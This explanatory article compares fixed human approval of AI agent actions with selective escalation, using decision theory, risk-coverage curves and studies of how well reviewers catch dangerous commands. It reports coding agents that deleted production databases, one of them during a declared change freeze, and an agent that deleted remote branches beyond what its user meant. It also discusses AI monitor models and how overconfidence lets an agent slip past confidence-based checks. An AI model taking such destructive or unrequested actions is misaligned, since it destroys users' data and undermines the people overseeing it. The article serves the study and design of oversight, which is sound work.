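# Selective escalation and learning to defer as substitutes for fixed human approval of AI decisions

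## Fixed approval, selective escalation and the argument for replacing one with the other

Under selective escalation, an AI system acts alone in most cases but escalates a case, meaning it pauses and hands the decision to a person, when the case is uncertain, hard to undo or outside the system's authority. The older arrangement is the approval gate, a rule that a person must approve every action of a given kind before the system carries it out. For example, a hospital whose software drafts prescriptions runs an approval gate if a doctor signs every one, and selective escalation if the doctor sees only those the software marks as doubtful.

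Machine-learning researchers study this division of labour under two names. Selective prediction lets a model abstain when it is not confident enough to answer. Learning to defer trains a system to send each case to the model or a human expert, whichever is likely to do better.

Much of the current debate concerns AI agents, programs built on a language model that can run commands, send email or spend money, sometimes hundreds of times in a session. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compared 15 agent systems and found that most asked for approval of individual commands or calls to outside services. Some makers have since moved away from that design. In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default in its coding agent, Claude Code, so that it no longer asks users to approve each action (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In November,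 Giri and Raina's *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (2026) announced a similar option for Amazon's coding tool.

### One agent, three proposed actions

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent proposes to edit one source file, install a package that the test needs, and delete a database that it mistakes for a leftover test copy. The database is live and holds the company's customer records. The agent estimates the probability that each action is right: 97% for the edit, 80% for the package (two packages have similar names), and 96% for the deletion.

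With a fixed gate on all three, the agent stops three times and the developer approves or rejects each request. The customer records survive if the developer reads the database name in the third prompt, after two harmless ones.

Escalation by confidence needs a threshold, the confidence below which a case goes to a person. For example, an agent with a 90% threshold might edit a file without asking, ask a person about a package, and then delete the wrong database without asking. It doesn't ask about the database because it has mistaken it for another one, and that mistake makes it more than 90% confident that the deletion is right.

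Escalation by consequence does not depend on the percentages. The agent edits the file without asking, because the developer can restore the old copy from version control. It installs the package if the project already lists it as a dependency, and otherwise asks, because installing a package can run a stranger's code. It refers the deletion to the developer however sure it is.

| Proposed action | Fixed gate | Escalation by confidence, threshold 90% | Escalation by consequence |
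|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a source file (97%) | Developer decides | Agent edits | Agent edits |
| Install a package (80%) | Developer decides | Developer decides | Agent installs if the project lists it; otherwise developer decides |
| Delete a database (96%) | Developer decides | Agent deletes | Developer decides |

Something close to the deletion happened in April 2026. A coding agent misread a routine task and erased the production database and backups of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, in nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the founder said that the hosting company's set-up allowed the deletion without confirmation; the host says that it has since restored the data. Requiring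 human approval for that one command would have given a person the chance to stop the deletion, though that person might have approved it.

A gate also has to be built into the software around the model. In July 2025 a Replit agent deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes (Fortune, 2025). Such a freeze protects the data only as long as the agent complies with it. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the model that checks actions treats a user's "don't push" as a reason to block, but it rereads the instruction from the conversation each time, and the instruction can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation. A user who needs a guarantee has to write a deny rule.

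Designers usually combine the criteria. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the combination as a formula:

$$\text{escalate} \iff p_{\text{success}} < \tau \;\lor\; \text{action} \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{irreversible}} \;\lor\; \text{cost} > B$$

Here p is the agent's estimated probability of success, τ is the threshold, and B is the amount the agent may spend on its own. The set A holds the irreversible actions, whose effects nobody can undo or whose reversal would be nearly as burdensome as the harm itself. The guide also lists confirmation before irreversible actions under approval gates, which is reasonable because a rule that sends every deletion to a person is an approval gate on deletions. Escalation by consequence therefore keeps a few gates and removes the others. The confidence test is the main departure from fixed approval, because the system's own estimate determines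 whether a person sees the case.

Sorting by consequence still takes judgement. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single mouse click can confirm a destructive operation, so the form of an action is a poor guide to its effects. Whether the agent has the authority to act is a separate question. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that was asked to "clean up old branches" and deleted branches on the remote server. The agent was able to do this, but the user may have meant only the local copies. *Think Before You Act* (2026) covers such cases by having the agent escalate whenever it is unsure whether an action is permissible, as well as when the action is irreversible or breaks a rule.

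Developers seem to want both kinds of trigger. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Of these, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous.

### What counts as escalation

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines escalation as an interruption that routes a decision to a higher authority and resumes execution only when that authority responds. The person who then decides, the reviewer, can often do more than approve or reject the action. For example, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents has both a plain confirmation step and a "return of control", which lets the reviewer change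 the details of the action before it runs.

Several other arrangements look similar but offer different protection. An agent that refuses a task also holds back the action, but it doesn't pass the decision to anyone else. If the coding agent declines to delete the database and moves on, the developer may never learn that there was a decision to make.

An agent that asks for advice still makes the decision itself. A good answer to "Which of these two databases is the test copy?" would prevent the disaster in the example, but the agent chooses what to do with that answer. The scale of autonomy that Wu and colleagues take from earlier research therefore has separate roles for the user as consultant and as approver.

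*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) lists review after the fact as a third pattern, alongside approval before execution and escalation on risk signals. Claude Code offers a mode like this, in which the agent edits files freely and the developer reviews the changes later. This works for source files, but later review can't restore a deleted database that has no backup.

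Escalation is most often confused with handing approval to another model. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer with limited file and network access, and needs approval to act outside it. A second model, called an AI reviewer, can give that approval in place of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because the same actions still need approval and only the approver changes. Claude Code's auto mode also has a second model check the riskier actions. When that model blocks an action, the agent normally looks for another approach, and Claude Code returns to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Kiro's option is closer to selective escalation because the checking model passes a case to the user whenever it cannot decide.

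The literature uses these terms loosely. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) uses "Approval Gate" for a design that blocks some actions outright, allows low-risk ones and sends only the rest to a person, which is selective escalation by the definitions above.

### Misses, false alarms and the value of a check

A miss is a harmful or wrong action that goes ahead, either because the system did not escalate it or because the reviewer approved it. A false alarm is a harmless action that the system blocks or escalates. Engineers' reports often give a false-negative rate, the share of dangerous actions that a checking model lets through. That rate leaves out the reviewer's mistakes, so it can understate the overall miss rate.

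In the example, assume the agent has picked the right package. The fixed gate produces two false alarms, plus a miss if the developer approves the deletion. Escalation by confidence produces one false alarm and one certain miss. Escalation by consequence produces at most one false alarm, and a miss only if the developer makes a mistake.

Coverage is the share of cases that the system decides without a person. It is zero at a fixed gate. In the example, escalation by confidence has a coverage of two thirds, as does escalation by consequence if the project already lists the package. Both save the developer the same amount of work, but the system destroys the customer records under one scheme and asks the developer first under the other. High coverage is therefore not evidence of safety. Deployed products have very high coverage. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent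 actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval, for a coverage of 92.8%. With an AI reviewer in the user's place, only three reached a person, and coverage rose to 99.97%. Giri and Raina report that, in a week of internal use of Kiro, about 30% of actions went to the checking model, which passed about 2% of those to the user, or roughly six of every thousand actions.

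The checkpoint value of a human check is the expected harm it prevents minus the burden it imposes in time, delay and attention, so it can be negative. To grade Claude Code sessions, Anthropic used a harm scale from 0 to 10, on which overwriting a scratch file scores 0 and deleting rows from a production database scores 7. A check on an action at the bottom of that scale takes up a developer's attention and prevents almost nothing. A check on the database deletion could prevent enough harm to outweigh the burden of thousands of checks that prevent nothing, provided that the reviewer stops the deletion.

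### The argument for substitution

The case for replacing fixed approval gates starts from a dilemma described in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*. When there are too many prompts, people approve by reflex, and when there are too few, irreversible damage gets through. The *Singapore Consensus* reports that Microsoft, responding to a US government consultation, argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. Giri and Raina write that approval prompts "only add value when the decision is real". Not every advocate would remove all gates. Anthropic, for example, still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

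Spelled out, the argument has five premises, and each could be false.

1. *Most approvals change nothing.* Users of both Claude Code and Kiro approve about 97% of requests. The premise fails if the few rejections prevent most of the harm, or if an agent proposes safer actions because a person will look at them.
2. *The system can tell which cases need a person.* This fails if the system is confident when it is wrong, as with the database, or if whatever sorts actions by consequence puts a dangerous one among the safe.
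3. *People judge well the cases they receive.* It fails if reviewers lack the time, context or skill to see what is wrong with an escalated case.
4. *The harm in cases nobody sees is tolerable.* One very large loss among thousands of unseen actions would make this false, and so would a small error that the system repeats in all of them.
5. *The gate serves no purpose except catching errors.* This fails if approval also settles who is responsible, or keeps people informed and in practice.

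A little algebra shows how the premises depend on one another. Let a gate cover N actions, of which escalation would send n to a person. Write p for the probability that an action is harmful, h for the harm if it goes ahead and c for the cost of one check. The reviewer stops a harmful action with probability d₁ at the gate and d₂ under escalation. The gate is worth the sum of p·h·d₁ over all N actions, minus N·c. Escalation is worth the sum of p·h·d₂ over the n escalated actions, minus n·c. Replacing the gate pays when

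$$(N-n)\,c \;+\; \sum_{\text{escalated}} p\,h\,(d_2-d_1) \;>\; \sum_{\text{unseen}} p\,h\,d_1$$

Replacing fixed approval with selective escalation reduces the number of checks people have to make, and may improve the reviewer's judgement because there is less to read. These benefits have to be weighed against the harm that fixed approval would have stopped in the cases no person now sees.

In an invented example, an agent proposes 1,000 actions, five of which would each do $10,000 of damage, and each check costs $2. Under fixed approval, the reviewer checks every action and stops 40% of the harmful ones, which prevents $20,000 of damage for $2,000 in checks, a net value of $18,000. Under escalation, the reviewer sees only 30 actions, gives each more attention, and stops 70% of the harmful ones. If those 30 include four of the five harmful actions, escalation is worth $27,940. If they include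 only two, it is worth $13,940, less than fixed approval. Coverage, the share of actions that skip review, is 97% in both cases. The reviewer's accuracy matters as much as the sorting. If four of the five harmful actions are escalated but the reviewer still stops only 40% of those seen, escalation is worth $15,940, which is also less than fixed approval.

This calculation assumes that fixed approval only catches errors. If approval has other uses, their value should count in favor of keeping it, but counting misses and false alarms won't measure that value.

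## How well people catch bad actions at fixed gates

Whether escalation beats a fixed gate depends heavily on d₁, the probability that a reviewer at the gate stops a harmful action. The invented example above assumed 40%. The largest measurement to date is much lower, while smaller independent experiments mostly found higher rates.

### The 1,053-tester study

Anthropic published the largest measurement in August 2026, in the article announcing Claude Code's new default. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for, and they worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so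 approving it did no damage.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier, Anthropic's name for the checking model in auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked six that the classifier allowed, so neither blocked the remaining 110. Using both would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

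Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue can explain only part of the failure, because testers were already approving about 83% of dangerous commands near the start. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the decline compares different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking through them quickly from the start.

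With a sample this large, chance could move the 13.6% by only about two points either way. It is less clear whether the testers behaved as developers do on their own systems. They had nothing of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that no command could do harm in a test environment. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests, and 82% said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment. About 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. On the other hand, people who know they are being watched usually take more care, and these commands were meant to be easy to spot. I think 13.6% is too low for a developer guarding a production system, but we can't tell from the study by how much.

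The comparison with the classifier is incomplete because Anthropic does not report how often the testers or the classifier blocked harmless commands in this study, and a reviewer who blocks everything would score 100%. Indiscriminate blocking is unlikely to explain the classifier's score, since Anthropic had earlier found that auto mode blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in its employees' real work. Those earlier tests also included 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. Some of these cases were included because an employee had denied the action, so attentive users do stop some overstepping.

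Anthropic was also defending a product change, and in the August article it chose to compare auto mode with a typical user clicking through prompts. In the earlier post, it called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action by hand. Both assessments can be true, and an organisation with trained, attentive reviewers should give more weight to the earlier one.

### Approval rates, allow-rules and flagged sessions

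Anthropic reads the 97% approval rate in Claude Code as a sign that many users approve by reflex. The rate can't show that by itself. Suppose a share q of requests is harmful, and that reviewers reject a share d of the harmful requests and a share f of the harmless ones. Then

$$\text{rejection rate} = q\,d + (1-q)\,f$$

Good agents would produce a high approval rate even with attentive reviewers. If one request in a thousand is harmful, catching all the harmful requests instead of none would raise the 3% rejection rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. OpenAI's AI reviewer for Codex approves 99.1% of the requests it receives, a higher share than Claude Code's users approve, yet Trębacz and colleagues found that it denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped.

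Users' settings are better evidence, because someone who writes a standing permission has deliberately given up the check. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow whole interpreters, such as Python, which has nearly the same effect. It is unclear whether those percentages are of all active users or only of those who wrote rules, so the share with very broad rules could be about a half or about a quarter. At some point, 62% of users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Trębacz and colleagues report that a "sizable minority" of users inside OpenAI allow every command that begins with "python".

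Outside evidence points the same way. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of trouble between agents and users' files.

 In 80 of the 105 cases that the 2026 paper traces partly to user review, the user had let the agent act without prompts.

These habits make a gate less protective across a whole group of users. If a quarter of sessions skip the prompts and reviewers stop 40% of harmful actions in the rest, the gate stops only 30% overall, assuming harmful actions are spread evenly across sessions. One remedy that keeps the reviewer is to ignore the broadest allow-rules. Claude Code already does this while auto mode is on, and a manual mode could do the same, though it would prompt users more often.

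Anthropic's last comparison uses real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on the 0-to-10 harm scale described earlier and on how explicitly the user had requested the action. Harm scoring 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

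These users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so those who chose auto mode may have had different tasks, skills or safeguards. Broad allow-rules may also have let some harmful commands through in manual sessions without anyone reading a prompt. If so, part of the gap reflects missing checks rather than poor judgement.

Both percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If, hypothetically, the safety systems flagged 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions per 100,000, which reverses the ranking. Anthropic does not give the actual flagging rates, which are needed to compare the two modes across all sessions.

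### Independent experiments with better results

People did much better in a preregistered experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the tasks and allowed 94.1% of those the tasks required. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

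The unrequested actions in Yan's study were not always dangerous. 88% of this group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, the group blocked about two thirds of the overreach. Only 21% of participants approved an unrequested public post saying that the user was travelling.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested what an approval prompt should show. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, and the problem is visible only in the earlier steps.

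Each of 80 volunteers judged 12 requests, half of them malicious. With a conventional prompt, they stopped 45% of the malicious requests. Adding the exact details of the action raised this to 57%, and adding the user's original instructions and a full log raised it to 68%. With a display of the steps' combined consequence, volunteers stopped 76%, although the sample was too small to establish that this was better than the log. Between the conventional prompt and the consequence display, the median decision time rose from 16 to 33 seconds, and approval of harmless requests fell from 92% to 86%.

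| Experiment | People deciding | Bad requests among those shown | Bad requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 20 | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence display | 20 | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Yan, approval of actions a model referred | 44 | 7 of 10 | 53.9% |

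The frequency of bad requests probably explains much of the spread in results. Someone who meets a bad request every second or third time has reason to keep reading, but Anthropic's testers had no such reason. Hossain and colleagues warn that habituation may become the main risk when violations are rare. Real gates resemble Anthropic's set-up in this respect, so the two smaller experiments probably overstate what people catch in daily use, although they do show that people can tell good requests from bad when they look.

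Experiments on related tasks give mixed results. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people reviewed a coding agent's finished work, some of which contained defects that the supplied checks didn't reveal. They found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects, and were highly confident in 79% of the cases they missed. Success rose from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers, though each group had only six or seven people. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), fewer than one in ten of 303 participants noticed when a compromised agent deceived them, and technical experts were often more susceptible. Expertise may help people find bugs but not make them more suspicious of the agent.

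How well escalation must work to match a gate depends on where reviewers fall in this range. In the invented example with 1,000 actions, fixed approval is worth $4,800 if the reviewer stops 13.6% of harmful actions. Escalation that sends the reviewer only two of the five harmful actions is worth more, at $13,940. With Yan's 59.6%, fixed approval is worth $27,800, and escalation must send four of the five to match it. Both comparisons assume that the reviewer stops 70% of the harmful actions that escalation sends. People who stop only 13.6% at a gate may not manage that.

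### Plans, prompts and the gates people take seriously

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, but 3% of its requests for individual actions. Rejecting a plan usually wastes little work, because the agent has not yet carried it out, and the user can compare the plan with what they wanted. A permission prompt interrupts the agent's work and often shows a command whose effects are hard to see. For instance, approving "python3 setup.py" lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

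The 39% is evidence that people engage with plans, but not that they catch more harm when reviewing them, since many rejections may only mean that the user prefers another approach. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 participants supervised agents on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based oversight, but participants were not correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they appeared.

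A plan would not have saved the customer records in the earlier example either. "Delete the leftover test database" is a sensible step, and the mistake becomes visible only when the agent names the database it is about to delete. Some check on the action itself is still necessary, and people do appear to examine certain actions more closely. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, although only 48% said they read permission requests carefully in general. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people supervised recordings of a web agent. They accepted much of what it did without further thought, but almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order.

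These results suggest that people take a gate seriously when it comes up rarely, describes a consequence they understand and concerns something they have a view on. Anthropic's testers approved most of the obviously dangerous commands, so obvious danger is not enough. Reducing the number of prompts may not be enough either. When a model in Yan's experiment handled eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten, participants blocked 53.9% of the overreach, no better than the 59.6% blocked by people who decided on every action. However, Yan's simulated day was short, and a cut from 18 prompts to ten is small compared with the hundreds a coding agent can generate.

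## When to escalate: selective prediction and the cost threshold

The rule for deciding which cases to send to a person comes from work on machines that read print. When worn type or electrical noise blurs a character, the machine can either guess it or reject it and leave it to a clerk. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated this choice as a problem in statistical decision theory, assigning a cost to every outcome and choosing the decision with the lowest expected cost. Handing a case over became known as the reject option, and the rule for when to do so as Chow's rule.

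### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that the system's proposed action is right. (In the earlier inequality comparing a gate with escalation, p was the probability of harm, which is 1 − p here.) A right action costs nothing, a wrong one costs w, and a review costs c. Assume at first that the reviewer never makes a mistake. Acting without asking has an expected cost of (1 − p)w, while escalating costs c whatever happens. Escalating is cheaper when

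$$c < (1-p)\,w \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p < 1-\frac{c}{w}$$

With c = 1 and w = 50, the threshold is 0.98. An action that is 99% likely to be right has an expected loss of 0.5, half the loss from a review, so the system should go ahead. At 90%, the expected loss is 5, so the system should escalate. The coding agent's three actions in the earlier example, at 97%, 80% and 96%, would all go to the developer.

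Review breaks even at the threshold. An action there has a 2% chance of being wrong, so reviewing fifty such actions costs 50 and prevents, on average, one error that would cost 50. In 1970 Chow worked out the trade-off between errors and rejections under the optimal rule. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that the slope of this trade-off curve equals the rejection threshold, expressed as a chance of error. As more actions are rejected and sent for review, each further error therefore takes more reviews to catch.

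The rule doesn't require an exact probability, only an estimate that falls on the correct side of the threshold. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), a rejection costs 0.2 and an error costs 1, so the threshold is 0.8 and the decision is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work showing that Chow's rule performs badly when the probability estimates are far off. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves the same threshold for agents built on language models and shows that overconfidence lowers the effective threshold by the amount of the bias.

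### Reviewers who miss errors

Now suppose the reviewer stops only a share r of wrong actions, but never rejects a right one. Escalating costs c plus the expected loss from errors that get past the reviewer, (1 − p)(1 − r)w. That is less than the cost of acting when

$$r\,(1-p)\,w > c \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p < 1-\frac{c}{r\,w}$$

The left-hand inequality says that the checkpoint value of this one review is positive.

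With the rate for Anthropic's testers, r = 0.136, and the same costs as before, the threshold falls from 0.98 to about 0.85. At this rate, a reviewer stops about one in every 7.4 wrong actions they review, so if an error costs less than about 7.4 reviews, no action is worth escalating at any confidence level.

The lower threshold doesn't mean that acting has become safer. For an action at 90%, acting has an expected cost of 5, while escalating costs 1 with a perfect reviewer and 5.32 with the 13.6% reviewer. Acting is slightly better than escalating to the 13.6% reviewer, but only because that review is close to useless, and it still has five times the expected cost of escalating to a perfect reviewer. An organisation in this position would gain more from raising r, for instance with the clearer prompts that Hossain and colleagues tested, than from moving the threshold.

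Real reviewers also reject good actions. If they reject a share f of right actions, and each rejection costs g, the threshold becomes

$$p < \frac{r\,w-c}{r\,w+f\,g}$$

For the people who decided on every action in Yan's experiment, r is 0.596 and f is 0.059. With w = 50, c = 1 and an assumed g of 10, the threshold is 0.948. Ignoring wrongful refusals would raise it to 0.966.

All these formulas treat r and c as constants. In practice, a reviewer is better at some kinds of case than others, and c rises with the number of escalations because reviewers have less attention to spare.

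### The fixed gate as a threshold of 1

An approval gate is the special case in which the threshold is 1. No real system is entirely certain, so every action falls below it. The formula gives 1 only when reviews cost nothing or errors are infinitely costly. A gate is therefore nearly optimal for actions like deleting a customer database, where a review costs almost nothing compared with the harm, provided the reviewer is competent. It is wasteful for routine actions. At p = 0.999 and w = 50, a review that costs 1 prevents at most 0.05 of expected loss.

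The gate works without any estimate of p, so an overconfident system can't bypass it. This comparison leaves out that advantage, and setting any threshold below 1 removes it.

### What models do when nobody sets a threshold

If the designer doesn't choose an escalation threshold, the model's default behaviour sets one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as predicting whether a lender would approve a loan. Each case came with the accuracy of a simple statistical predictor, and the model then chose between acting on its prediction and escalating. From these choices they estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same family. Llama 3.3 70B escalated so readily that its estimate was above 100%. Model size did not predict the threshold. These models are well behind the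 current best and the numbers have probably changed, but there is no reason to expect a newer model's default threshold to match a particular organisation's costs.

Models make better escalation decisions when they are told the costs. If an error costs four times as much as an escalation, a model should escalate when the probability that its answer is correct (p) is below 75%. GPT-5-mini made the lower-cost choice in 64.7% of cases when the prompt left out the costs, in 75.8% when the prompt included them, and in 87.1% when it also had more room to reason. Training a small Qwen model to write out the expected-cost calculation made its choices almost perfect, even on a film-recommendation task left out of the training. But when the researchers removed the stated accuracy, the model made up a figure, typically 75–85%, and chose correctly only 48–68% of the time at the four-to-one ratio. Its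 arithmetic was still right, so the hard part is knowing p rather than learning the rule.

### The risk–coverage curve

A designer who doesn't trust the system's percentages can check how it performs at every threshold. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe a selective system by its coverage and its risk, meaning the average loss on the cases it accepts. If every error counts the same, risk is the error rate among accepted cases. Plotting risk against coverage as the threshold moves gives the risk–coverage curve.

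The ten invented cases below are ranked by confidence. Each row shows what happens if the system accepts that case and every case above it.

| Rank | Confidence | Outcome | Coverage | Error rate among accepted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | Right | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 98% | Right | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 96% | Right | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 95% | Right | 40% | 0% |
| 5 | 93% | Wrong | 50% | 20.0% |
| 6 | 90% | Right | 60% | 16.7% |
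| 7 | 85% | Right | 70% | 14.3% |
| 8 | 80% | Wrong | 80% | 25.0% |
| 9 | 70% | Right | 90% | 22.2% |
| 10 | 60% | Wrong | 100% | 30.0% |

The area under the curve condenses the ranking into one number, and lower is better. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, compute it on a finite list as the average of the last column:

$$\text{area} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_{(i)}$$

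where R₍ᵢ₎ is the error rate among the i most confident cases. Here it is 0.128. With the three errors at the bottom of the list it would be 0.065, the best possible for a system that gets three cases in ten wrong. A random order would average 0.30.

Swapping the outcomes of the first and fifth cases makes the system wrong where it is most confident. This raises the area to 0.337, which is worse than random, and the only way to avoid accepting an error is to escalate every case. In a list of ten cases ranked by confidence, a mistake in first place adds 29 times as much to the area as a mistake in last place. Luo and colleagues turn this weighting into a training reward that penalizes a language model most for its most confident errors. They report a better trade-off between risk and coverage than from training for correctness or calibration.

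Confidence is calibrated when it matches actual frequency, so that claims made at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Chow's formula requires calibration, but the curve depends only on how the cases are ranked, so halving every percentage in the table would leave it unchanged. Luo and colleagues stress that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good ranking. For example, a system that gives 70% to all ten cases is perfectly calibrated on this list, but its scores can't be used to choose which three to escalate.

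How much a threshold saves depends on the reviewer. With c = 1, w = 50 and a perfect reviewer, the best policy accepts the top four cases and sends the rest to review, for a total cost of 6. A fixed gate costs 10, and accepting everything costs 150. With the reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors, the expected totals are 135.6, 139.6 and 150, so even the best threshold saves less than a tenth of the cost of accepting everything.

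The left end of a measured curve is somewhat unreliable because it rests on few cases. Under the bound in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), 50 accepted cases are enough to estimate the error rate to within about 19 percentage points at 95% confidence, and estimating it to within two points takes 5,000.

### Choosing a threshold on held-out data

Many organisations find it easier to name an acceptable error rate than to price an error. They can maximise coverage while keeping the error rate among accepted cases below a target. Or they can set the share of cases sent to reviewers by how many the reviewers have time for, and minimise the error rate among the rest. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) prove in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that both problems have the same kind of solution as Chow's, which is to rank cases by expected loss and escalate those above a threshold.

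A target or a quota therefore implicitly sets how many reviews preventing an error is worth. In the table, a team that can review only three cases in ten accepts the case at 85% and escalates the one at 80%. If those confidences are accurate and the reviewer makes no mistakes, the team is acting as if preventing one error were worth between five and seven reviews. The team might disagree with that figure if someone pointed it out.

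When many thresholds are tried on past cases, some will meet the target error rate by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, correct for this. They start with a trained classifier and labelled cases that were not used to train it. For each candidate threshold, they count the errors among accepted cases and compute an upper bound on the true error rate. If the bound is below the target, they loosen the threshold; otherwise they tighten it, halving the range of candidates each time. They split the allowed probability of failure, δ, across the steps so that the guarantee still holds after the search.

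They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, using about 5,000 images to choose the threshold and about 5,000 others to check it. The classifier was wrong about 6.5% of the time when it classified every image. With δ at one in a thousand, a target error rate of 5% allowed 96.0% coverage, a 2% target 84.7% and a 1% target 78.6%. At the 1% target, the error rate on the images used for checking was 0.92%. Lowering the target from 5% to 1% raised the share of cases left for people from 4% to 21%.

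The same approach works for language models, although sometimes no threshold passes. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, sampled ten answers to each question and used the spread in their meanings as the uncertainty score. They repeated the procedure on 100 random splits of a commonsense quiz, with a 5% error target. With the tighter of their two bounds, Qwen2.5-14B had a passing threshold on every split and answered 66% of the questions. Vicuna-7B, a weaker model, never had one. When no threshold passes, the designer learns that this model and this score can't support the target on the available data.

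### What the guarantee leaves open

The guarantee applies to the average error rate across accepted cases. Suppose a system accepts 980 file edits, all correct, and 20 deletions, ten of them wrong. Its overall error rate is 1%, so it meets a 1% target while getting half its deletions wrong. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) documents a milder version, where abstaining raises average accuracy but widens the gaps between groups. Separate thresholds for each type of action help if there are enough labelled cases of each type.

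Narrowing a guarantee to smaller and smaller groups doesn't produce one for a single case. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) discusses a related guarantee, that a set of predictions will contain the true answer. This guarantee holds on average over a population, but an exact version for a given individual is impossible without assumptions about the data. According to *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025), when cases vary continuously, any method that tried to provide the exact version would have to return a trivial set. The counterpart in escalation would be to send every case to a person.

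The cases used to set the threshold must also resemble the cases that come later. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) applies such a guarantee to checking mathematical answers, and says the guarantee covers only the complete, frozen pipeline. A new model, prompt or tool therefore requires a new threshold. A confidence threshold handles ambiguous cases but not novel ones, because a system can be confident about something unlike anything in its training data. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, distinguish between rejecting these two kinds of cases, and cite a medical system that rejects novel ones by abstaining on patients younger than those it was trained on.

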